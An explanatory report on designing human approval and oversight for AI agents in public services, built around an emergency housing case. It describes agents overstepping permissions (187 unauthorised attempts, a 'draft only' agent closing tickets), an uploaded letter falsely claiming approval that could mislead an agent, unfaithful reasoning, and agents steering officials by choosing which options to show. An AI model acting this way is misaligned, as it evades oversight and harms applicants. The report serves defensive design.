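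### Making the agent check the rules first

One way to keep an agent within the law is to make it compare each important action with a set of written rules before it acts. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, arrange these rules in four layers, and the higher layer prevails if two rules conflict. In a housing office, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What it covers | Possible rule in the housing office |
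|---|---|---|
| Global | Every agent in the organisation | Make no payment until an official approves it |
| Workflow | One service | Require a parent's or guardian's statement, or grounds for an exception |
| Agent | One agent's job | Read social-services records but never change them |
| Situational | A temporary condition | Send every case involving a child to the duty manager over a holiday weekend |

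Software adds the applicable rules to the model's instructions. The agent then states what it intends to do and reasons about whether the rules permit it. If they do, it proceeds. If a different action would comply, it revises the plan and checks again. It refers the matter to a person if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it cannot tell whether the rules permit the action. Bandara and colleagues also recommend giving the reason for each rule, which they expect to help the agent apply the rule to situations its author did not foresee.

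The method was tested on agents that manage a supermarket supply chain, using four scenarios with ten runs each. The agents made the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and each check took 0.65 seconds on average. The agents should have referred the matter to a person in 20 runs, and did so in 19. In the other run, an agent failed to refer a purchase order for $45,000, although one of its rules required human approval above $10,000.

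That failure is more informative than the overall score. The agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict, but then reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. An ordinary line of code comparing the order with the limit would have stopped it every time.

Bandara and colleagues argue that rules built into an agent's reasoning produce more robust behaviour than limits imposed from outside. Their experiment does not establish this, because it did not compare the two approaches. It also had only 40 runs, so its 38 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

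The agent's own check is likely to be weaker. The same model proposes the action and judges it, so a mistake about the facts can go undetected. If the housing agent has missed the aunt, it will check the exception against a file that does not mention her. Text that the agent reads can also mislead it. Someone might upload a letter containing the sentence "The duty manager has already approved this payment", and the agent might accept it as true. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that they built no dedicated defence against such manipulation, and suggest a separate enforcement layer as a backup where an organisation needs certainty.

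Singapore's IMDA likewise distinguishes controls in an agent's prompt from structural and rule-based ones. A payment system that refuses any transfer without an official's approval does not depend on what the model infers about the duty manager. But such software works best for limits a programmer can define exactly. It can compare an amount with a threshold, but cannot easily determine whether a frightened 17-year-old could reasonably have obtained a signature. For rules that require this kind of judgement, the agent's check is still useful as a first pass, provided an official makes the decision.

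### Reliability over a whole case

Even a 95% success rate on single decisions can leave many files with errors, because an agent may take dozens of steps to prepare one file. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, only about two files in three will be free of error, assuming the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. IMDA warns that an agent can also misread its instructions or drift from its earlier plan.

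Much of the evidence about long tasks comes from software engineering. A common measure is the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This is a sensible way to compare agents, but a housing office could not operate with a 50% success rate. Agents succeed 99% of the time only on much shorter tasks.

A very high score on software tasks would not show how well an agent reasons about circumstances and ethics. A programmer can usually test a program by running it, and an agent can use the same tests to find and fix its own mistakes. But if the housing agent overlooks the aunt, no test fails and no error message appears. Some of the facts may not be in any record, because only the youth worker knows them. The correct answer may also depend on a discretion that two officials would exercise differently, which makes it hard to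 score the agent.

The supply-chain experiment has a similar limitation. Its rules concerned order values, approved suppliers and irreversible actions, all of which are much clearer than "cannot reasonably obtain".

A housing office would learn more by testing the agent on its own closed cases. It could run the agent several times on each file, changing the wording of the request and the order of the documents. Experienced caseworkers could then count the missed facts, misapplied rules and recommendations that changed between runs. Cases that went to appeal would be especially useful, because a tribunal has already said what the office should have done. However, old files contain only what caseworkers recorded, so they cannot show whether the agent would have asked for information that nobody wrote down.

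### What written reasoning reveals

The Australian Government tells agencies to explain how their agents reach decisions. One method it suggests is to ask the model to "think step-by-step" and keep the resulting text, known as a chain of thought. This text is a faithful explanation only if it describes what actually led to the answer.

The experiments on wording give a reason to doubt that an agent's explanation always states the real cause of its recommendation. Suppose a model recommends refusal because the official wrote "excuse" and not "insist". An explanation that discussed only safety, fairness and the purpose of the rule would be unfaithful, even if everything in it were true, because it would leave out the wording that caused the recommendation.

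The reasoning that models write before an answer also tends to emphasise moral duties, while the explanations they give afterwards tend to emphasise consequences. An official who asks the agent to justify its recommendation may therefore get a new argument rather than an account of its original reasoning.

Sometimes the official cannot see the original reasoning. *MoReBench* notes that companies with closed models tend to provide a generated summary of the chain of thought instead. The benchmark also compared the quality of models' reasoning with the quality of their final answers. The correlation was weak (0.21), or moderate (0.47) after correcting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant. These results give an office little basis for treating a well-reasoned text as a guarantee of a good answer, though they do not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful.

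A chain of thought is still worth keeping because it can expose a mistake. If the agent writes that the applicant has no relatives nearby, an official who knows about the aunt can see the error and stop there. But a chain of thought with no visible mistakes may still leave out whatever produced the recommendation. It may also contain sensitive details about the applicant or the family, so the Australian guidance suggests using a separate record of the decision where the reasoning could reveal personal information.

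The official doesn't have to settle what happened inside the model in order to check the recommendation. In the housing case, the official can verify:

- **the sources:** whether the youth worker's note exists, who wrote it and when, and whether it concerns this applicant or another pupil with the same name
- **the facts:** whether the note describes violence at home, or whether the agent's summary has turned a vague concern into a definite statement
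- **the rule:** whether the agent has cited the current version, and whether the exception covers a missing statement
- **the calculation:** whether the number of nights, the rate and the first payment agree

These checks work only for what the agent has included. To look for omissions, the official needs a list of the searches the agent ran and the records it opened. The software around the model should produce this list automatically, because a list the model writes from memory could have the same gaps as its summary. The Australian guidance recommends collecting this kind of data while the agent runs. In the housing case, the list would show that the agent opened the social-services record that mentions the aunt, but the official would still have to read that record.

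## How does an approval layer work?

An approval layer is the software and procedures that hold an agent's proposed action, show it to an official, and execute or refuse it. The official has time to read the record that mentions the aunt only if the layer holds the booking.

### Seven steps from proposal to record

The agent first proposes an exact action. A proposal such as "Find the applicant somewhere to stay" is too vague, because the official can't tell what will happen after approving it. A usable proposal specifies the applicant, the hostel, the 14 nights starting on Friday, the amount and recipient of the first payment, and the full text of the letter to the applicant.

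Software then classifies the proposal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one order for the checks. The software first applies rules that forbid actions, which always prevail, so it would reject a request to delete the applicant's file. It then applies rules that permit low-risk actions, such as opening a record. Anything that neither set of rules covers, including the booking, goes to a person. Other systems use a language model to classify actions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), whose agents browse the web and write code, a model reads the proposed action and its history, and has instructions to require approval if unsure. That model can misjudge an action, so a housing office would be safer with a fixed rule that sends every booking and payment to an official.

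In the third step, the approval layer, which sits between the agent and the booking system, intercepts the agent's request and holds it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, built a prototype of such a layer. It can let a request through, block it, remove part of it (such as a confidential detail), or pause it for a person. In 75 test runs, they let the agents see tools that they had no authority to use. The agents attempted 187 actions outside their authority, and the software refused them all. A script approved every request that needed a human reviewer, so the test shows that software can stop an action but provides no evidence about reviewers' judgement.

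The official then sees the proposal and the evidence for it, and can approve or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that some products also let people edit an action or attach comments. The housing official might shorten the booking to three nights, or ask whether anyone has rung the aunt. The software has to check an edited booking again as a new proposal. If the official asks a question, the agent goes back to the records while the booking stays on hold.

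Once the official approves, the approval layer itself sends the booking. It should then check that the hostel, dates and payment recorded in the booking system match the proposal.

Finally, the software stores a record of the proposal, the evidence on the screen, the official's response and the result. The Government of Canada advises departments to keep logs of agents' actions in a system that the agents cannot change. Otherwise an agent that booked the wrong hostel could also overwrite the entry showing which hostel the official approved. The Canadian guide recommends logging each tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information involved, but logging the information itself only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it. The housing office would need to log the hostel and dates the official saw, because an investigator could not reconstruct the approval without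 them.

### What makes an approval binding

These steps protect the applicant only if the approval is binding: the office's systems do what the official approved and nothing else.

The office must first make sure that the agent does not have the credential (a password or digital key) to act alone. Suppose the agent has the payment password and has been instructed to wait for approval. If it mistakes an uploaded letter for proof of approval, it can make the payment without the official's approval. If only the approval layer has the password, the same mistake just produces another request for the official to consider.

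The agent must also be unable to give itself more access. The Australian Government specifies this in an addendum to its AI technical standard; the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum in June. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing that takes this precaution. Its agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions.

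An approval must also cover one exact version of the action. In the housing case, the official approves a room at one hostel, but the hostel fills up and the agent substitutes another, two streets from the parents' home. Software that checks only whether the official has approved "a booking" would allow the switch. The approval layer can instead calculate a short code, called a hash, from every detail of the approved action and recalculate it just before the action is carried out. If the hostel, a date or a word of the letter has changed, the codes differ and the software blocks the action. The same check would also stop a letter that promised six months when the official had approved two weeks, the problem that *Pintarich* left unresolved for applicants.

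An approval should expire and work only once. If the booking system breaks down on Friday and recovers the following Thursday, an approval with no time limit could still book a hostel room for someone who has since moved in with an aunt. A reusable approval could pay the hostel twice if the agent resends a request after a slow connection. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a safeguard against such duplicates in a prototype for financial transfers. In each of 100 runs, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorisation succeeded. All four authors work for a security company and present the prototype as a demonstration, not as software ready for use.

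Some commercial products use much looser limits. In the coding assistant that the technology company Tencent described to IMDA, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent within a project. That may suit a programmer who runs the same test many times a day. If a housing office handled payments this way, an official who approved one payment could release all the later ones too.

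An approval should lapse if the facts behind it change, even before it expires. Suppose the official approves the booking at 3 p.m., the aunt rings at 4 p.m. to offer her spare room, and the booking system processes its queue at 5 p.m. Software that treats everything in the queue as settled will book the hostel anyway. Shajari (2026) addresses this problem in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* by numbering each version of an agent's authority. If the agent's limits change while an order is in the queue, the number changes, and the system refuses the old order just before it would take effect. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading.

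The housing office could use the same method if its staff recorded the aunt's call and her offer where the software could read them, instead of on a sticky note.

None of these properties makes the approval correct. Wu and colleagues state that their checks don't establish that the evidence is true or that the software has captured what the person intended. If the official never learns about the aunt, the approval layer will carry out the booking as approved, even though the applicant may not have needed it.

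### The "draft only" agent that closed tickets

An approved action can also have effects that nobody approved. In the Government of Canada's invented example, the "draft only" service agent closed clients' tickets because some of its actions triggered a rule in the ticketing system.

The Canadian guide then describes the same scenario with safeguards. The agent runs in a "draft only" mode and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure anyway, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Employees have a one-click stop button and a tested procedure for reopening tickets. During the surge, some tickets still close, but employees notice immediately and reopen them.

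The Canadian guide counts this as a success, which is fair because a closed ticket is easy to reopen. But the safeguards only detected and reversed the closures. They did not prevent them, because the restriction applied to the agent and a rule in the ticketing system closed the tickets. To prevent the closures, the team would have had to change that rule so that no action by the agent could close a ticket.

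Repair would not be enough in the housing case. Suppose the official approves a room and the booking system automatically posts a confirmation to the applicant's registered address, which is the parents' home. The official never sees the letter, but a violent parent learns from it where the applicant is staying, and that disclosure cannot be undone.

The office therefore has to identify side effects before the agent starts work. It can run each permitted action in a test copy of its systems and compare the records, messages and payments before and after. Staff should include actions that look harmless, such as saving a draft or sending an email, because a hostel might treat any email from the office as a booking. For each unwanted effect, the office can switch off the rule that causes it or block the action. If an effect has to remain, the approval screen should show it as part of the action.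 The office needs to repeat the test whenever a connected system changes, because an update to the booking software could restore the letter even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Single actions, whole plans and batches

An official can approve each action separately, a plan before the agent starts, or a batch of similar actions together.

An official who approves actions one at a time can check the exact details of each, such as the hostel, the dates or the letter, but may miss the combined effect of several actions. Suppose the official has told the agent that the hostel may receive only the applicant's name and arrival time. The agent copies part of the youth worker's note into a file called "arrival details", and three steps later asks to send that file to the hostel. The hostel is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine even though the file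 contains part of the note.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it calls a cumulative authorization failure, in which an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals attaches a file it built from raw invoices. The paper proposes software that records where each file's contents came from. If an agent reads a confidential record and then writes a new file, the software treats the new file as possibly confidential too. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have copied nothing, but it ensures that renaming the file doesn't hide its origin.

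A plan shows the official what the agent intends to do and in what order. If the plan is to search the records, book a room and then ring the aunt, the official can move the call before the booking. IMDA suggests that in complex cases, editing a plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. But the agent hasn't yet worked out the details, so an official might approve "Confirm family circumstances" without realising that the agent may do this by emailing the parents. Approving the plan should therefore permit the searches, but the agent should ask the official to approve emails, bookings and payments once their details are known.

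If the official sees the agent's work only at the end, an early mistake may mean redoing all the later work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The researchers chose those points with a mathematical model, so the result doesn't support interrupting an official at every step.

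Approving actions in a batch saves the most time. The data company Terminal 3 gave IMDA the example of its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total transfer. Hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The director can see the rules and the total, but a ceiling does not reveal an error in one employee's pay. The total would still be correct if the agent overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount.

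The housing office could reasonably approve 40 hostel payments in a batch if officials had already decided each case and the screen listed every recipient and highlighted unusual amounts. Approving 40 exceptions in a batch is much harder to defend, because each depends on whether that applicant could reasonably have obtained the statement, and an official with discretion has to consider each case individually.

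### Who chooses the options?

The agent chooses what to propose before the official approves anything. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the bank Santander's AI lab argue that this can give the agent power over a decision even when a person makes the final choice. The agent influences which options exist, which ones the person sees, and how they are ordered and explained.

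They call the set of all actions that the rules permit Y, and the smaller set that the agent shows S. The official chooses from S, and so will almost never choose an action that is in Y but not in S. In the housing case, Y includes booking a room for the weekend and ringing the aunt on Monday. If the screen offers only a 14-night booking or a refusal, the official will probably approve the booking to avoid leaving a 17-year-old with nowhere safe to sleep.

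A reviewer who checks each option separately cannot find the problem, because every option in S may be lawful, well explained and properly logged. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call it "cosmetic alignment" when a system meets all its procedural requirements but steers outcomes away from what the organisation intended.

Human caseworkers have always had this power too, since they draft the recommendations that senior officials sign. But a caseworker who habitually forgets about relatives affects only some of the files, and a colleague may notice the difference. If one agent prepares all 40 files, it can make the same omission in all of them, and the official has nothing to compare them with.

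De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz go further, claiming that in many regulated fields with irreversible actions, this power is often a dominant source of risk compared with poor reasoning or badly chosen objectives. Their experiments tested whether software could limit an agent's influence in financial scenarios. The software could stop the agent from guaranteeing the outcome, although choices still tended to concentrate on some options. These results do not establish the claim about relative risk. The experiments also assume an agent that exploits every opportunity to get the result it is optimising for. The housing agent could have the same influence without pursuing a particular result, for example if it left out the weekend booking because few old files contained one.

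They propose generating and narrowing down the options with software outside the agent's control, and treating no action as a proper outcome. A simpler approach would be for a housing office's staff to write a standard list of options for each type of case, which the approval layer would always show in full and in the same order. The agent would add its reasons under each option, and the official could enter one that wasn't on the list. The agent might still give reasons that favour its preferred option, but it could no longer hide the weekend booking.

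### What the approval screen should show

The standard list is one part of the approval screen. The rest should give the official the means to disagree with the agent, and as little of it as possible should depend on the agent's own account:

| Item on the screen | Entry in the housing case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Book a named hostel for 14 nights from Friday, make the first payment, and send the attached letter | The request that the approval layer will execute |
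| Legal basis | The rule on signed statements, its exception, and the official's authority to apply it | The office's current rules and list of delegations |
| Disputed facts | Nobody has established whether the applicant could obtain the statement | The agent, with links to the records |
| Strongest contrary evidence | The applicant stayed at an aunt's flat for two weeks in the spring | A separate search for evidence against the recommendation |
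| Omitted options | Book the weekend only and ring the aunt | The office's standard list, compared with the agent's proposal |
| Effect on the person | Approval provides a room tonight; refusal may send the applicant back to a violent home | The agent, with links to the evidence |
| Reversibility | The office can cancel later nights but cannot undo a disclosure to the parents | The office's map of actions and side effects |

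The search for contrary evidence is the hardest part to do well. If the office uses the same model for the recommendation and the search, both may miss the aunt. Officials will probably learn to ignore a search that always produces an objection, however trivial. The screen should also state when the search found nothing and list the records it covered, because "no contrary evidence" means little if the search never opened the social-services file.

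IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear and to avoid long logs or raw data. It also recommends adding information such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. Confidence scores should be read with some caution, because an agent that has overlooked relevant information may still give a high score.

Hossain and colleagues tested how the design of an approval screen affects what people approve. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, gave each person one of four screens, and asked them to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of these unsafe requests with a plain prompt, 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log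 but combined them to state what the action would do, for example that it would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoices. People who used this screen approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. People also took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the plain prompt (a median of 33.2 seconds against 16.3) and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

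The consequence screen still seems worth adopting, since it was also a little quicker to use than the log. But its users approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though the statements it showed were correct in this experiment. In a separate test, the software that works out the consequences detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so officials would sometimes see a reassuring screen for an unsafe action.

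IMDA also suggests that the kind of response an official must give should depend on the action. An official can just approve or reject a request to open a database, but might have to write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. Requiring reasons for both answers removes an incentive to agree with the agent, because approving no longer takes less effort than refusing. That incentive returns if the agent fills in the justification and the official only has to click.

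### When nobody answers

At 5.30 p.m. on Friday, the booking may still be awaiting approval from an official who has gone home. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI systems, lets the software either end the action or keep it on hold when a request for approval runs out of time. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval arrangements fail, such as when supervisors are unreachable or an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. The housing agent might do the latter if the hostel added a taxi service to its booking system.

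The same principle can apply to missing evidence. Hossain and colleagues designed software that classifies an action as "unknown" if it cannot trace where a file's contents came from. In the cautious setting they tested, the software blocks unknown actions as well as clear violations.

Letting an action proceed if nobody objects within an hour would replace a human in the loop with a human on the loop, who may be absent during that hour.

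Refusal by default prevents an unauthorised booking but leaves the applicant with nowhere to sleep. The software should pass the request to a deputy or duty officer with the same legal authority, and keep trying until somebody responds. It should also tell the applicant that the office has not yet made a decision, because a blocked booking is not a refusal of the application. For emergency housing, the office needs someone on duty on Friday night, and would need several people in a wider crisis.

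## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes and miss others. Even when a duty officer is available to review a case, they still have to notice if the agent's summary leaves out someone relevant, such as an aunt. Reviewers also change some correct recommendations into wrong decisions, so an approval step can do harm as well as good.

### How review changes the error rate

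Call the agent's error rate e: the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers identify and correct. The share of correct recommendations that reviewers spoil is f. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The part before the plus sign covers the agent's mistakes that reviewers miss. The part after it covers the mistakes that reviewers add.

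Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and human reviewers check every case. They correct 40% of the errors, which leaves 300, but they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 190. The office ends up with 490 wrong decisions, only 10 fewer than if it had accepted every recommendation without paying for review.

Review reduces the number of mistakes only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f, where e is the agent's error rate, d is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. At an error rate of 5%, d has to be more than 19 times f. The required ratio rises as the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the agent gets only 100 cases wrong and d and f stay the same, reviewers correct 40 decisions and spoil 198, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 258.

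The formula treats all mistakes as equal, so this doesn't show that the office should dismiss its reviewers. The 200 corrected cases might include every applicant the agent would have sent back to a violent home, while the 190 spoiled ones might be bookings that were a night too short. Most people would accept that trade-off. An office that wants to rely on this argument has to record how serious the mistakes were as well as their number.

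The formula also assumes that somebody can say which decisions are wrong, which is easier for an overpayment than for a matter of discretion.

### What lowers the catch rate

Automation bias can lead officials to follow advice against the evidence or to overlook what the software leaves out. In the first case, an official reads about the aunt but approves the 14-night booking anyway because the agent recommended it. In the second, the official never looks for relatives because the agent's summary didn't mention any. The approval screen can help with the first error by displaying contrary evidence, but it helps much less with the second, since it may have the same gap as the summary.

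Time pressure makes both errors more likely. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that productivity targets can make deference a rational habit. If a manager counts how many files the housing official clears by 5 p.m., every call to an aunt leaves the official less time to clear files, and most calls will turn up nothing.

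Most of an agent's recommendations are right, so reviewers rarely have a mistake to find, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reading a case file is a different task, but I know of no reason to expect people to be better at it.

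Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed doctors at four Polish clinics who had started to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a housing official who hasn't assembled a file from scratch for two years will probably be slower to notice when something is missing from one. IMDA recommends that organisations maintain employees' "tradecraft and foundational skills" for this reason, and so that work can continue if the agent fails.

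Finally, the official usually sees the recommendation before forming a view. Someone who has just read "grant the exception" is likely to search the records for evidence that supports it. Spatola reports that, in his own research, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large this problem would be in a government office.

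### Do officials defer to algorithms?

The experimental evidence for automation bias, the tendency to defer more to machines than to people, is more mixed than commonly thought. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often in any of the experiments, including the last, whose participants were civil servants.

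This finding is narrower than it sounds because the experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, and people can defer too much to both. A housing official who trusts the agent as much as they would trust an experienced colleague has no automation bias by this test, but will still miss the aunt if they don't normally check that colleague's summaries.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare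 benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families with the help of a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert as the scandal recedes.

Selective adherence is a problem for an approval step because officials may catch the agent's mistakes more often for some groups of applicants than for others. An office could have a respectable average catch rate despite this difference.

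The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested discrimination more directly in a 2023 experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

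One group decided without AI help. Another received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians.

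Yet the professionals followed neither AI very closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

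Both descriptions are accurate, and I think the combination is the interesting part.

A weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination, so officials who often disagree with an agent may still be adopting its bias. The setting was artificial, though, because the professionals compared strangers on six characteristics, with no records to consult and no duty to give reasons. Even in recruitment, Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions.

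### When does a person improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

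People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when approving or rejecting a proposal.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

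Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In another, participants classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. By the formula, people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. People checking hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

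Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In a housing office, this means an official adds most when they know something the agent doesn't, such as how a particular hostel treats teenagers or what a youth worker means by "unsettled at home". An official who knows only what is in the agent's summary is closer to the people who were guessing about hotel reviews.

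Two popular remedies made no significant difference on average: showing an explanation with the AI's answer, and showing how confident the AI was. This weakens the case for approval screens that rely on a confidence score and a paragraph of reasons. However, the results varied a lot between experiments, and a particular explanation may still help with a particular task.

These experiments are now of little use for estimating the size of the effects. Nearly all used older systems that produced a label or a score, whereas a language model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also needed tasks that the AI and the person could each complete alone, which excludes tasks that require both. Comparing an official who uses AI with whichever of the two does better alone is a severe test for government, because the law may not allow the AI to decide alone, however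 accurate it is.

Later work with language models points to a similar problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. All 44 had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

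The experiment by Hossain and colleagues on approval screens is closer to an official's job. Its results imply that participants caught between 45% and about 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen, but these figures probably overstate how many an official would catch. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, whereas an official might see one bad recommendation in 20 or in 100. Participants also reviewed too few requests to become bored or fall into a habit of trust.

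### Michigan, Poland and Claude Code

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by benefit claimants. The system compared records from claimants and employers, and treated many discrepancies or unanswered questionnaires as fraud. Claimants then faced heavy financial penalties.

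The agency later reviewed these fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that the system had made by itself, 85% were wrong. Of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong.

If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, people corrected roughly half of the system's mistakes. But nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so staff may have handled the cases with better evidence of fraud. "Some involvement" could also mean much less than a review of the whole file. About 9,900 people or claims still ended up with a wrong finding of fraud after a member of staff had taken part. MiDAS used fixed rules, not a language model, so its error rate is no guide to that of a modern agent. Agencies can still learn from it that human involvement is not enough to fix a system that is wrong most of the time.

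Officials who have the power to overrule a computer may seldom use it. From 2014, local job centres in Poland used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abolished the system in 2019.

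The catch rate can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. The clerks' reasons are stronger evidence against relying on human review. A clerk who fears a supervisor's reaction will let a mistake through even after noticing it, and improving the screen would not change that.

The best data on ordinary use of AI agents come from programmers. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for newer users.

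That may be a sensible way to supervise code, which programmers can test. Programmers also bear the consequences of mistakes they miss, whereas in the housing office the applicant does. An interruption doesn't always mean the user has caught a mistake, because users also interrupt to add information or change their minds.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems.

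The second claim is more important. If Green is right, an ineffective approval step does harm as well as wasting time. Suppose a city councillor objects to buying the housing agent because it sometimes overlooks relatives. The supplier answers that an official will approve every exception, so the councillor drops the objection and the council buys the agent. When it later puts a teenager in the wrong place, the supplier and the managers can both blame the official who approved the booking. Without the promise of human review, the council might have insisted on fixing the agent or decided not to buy it.

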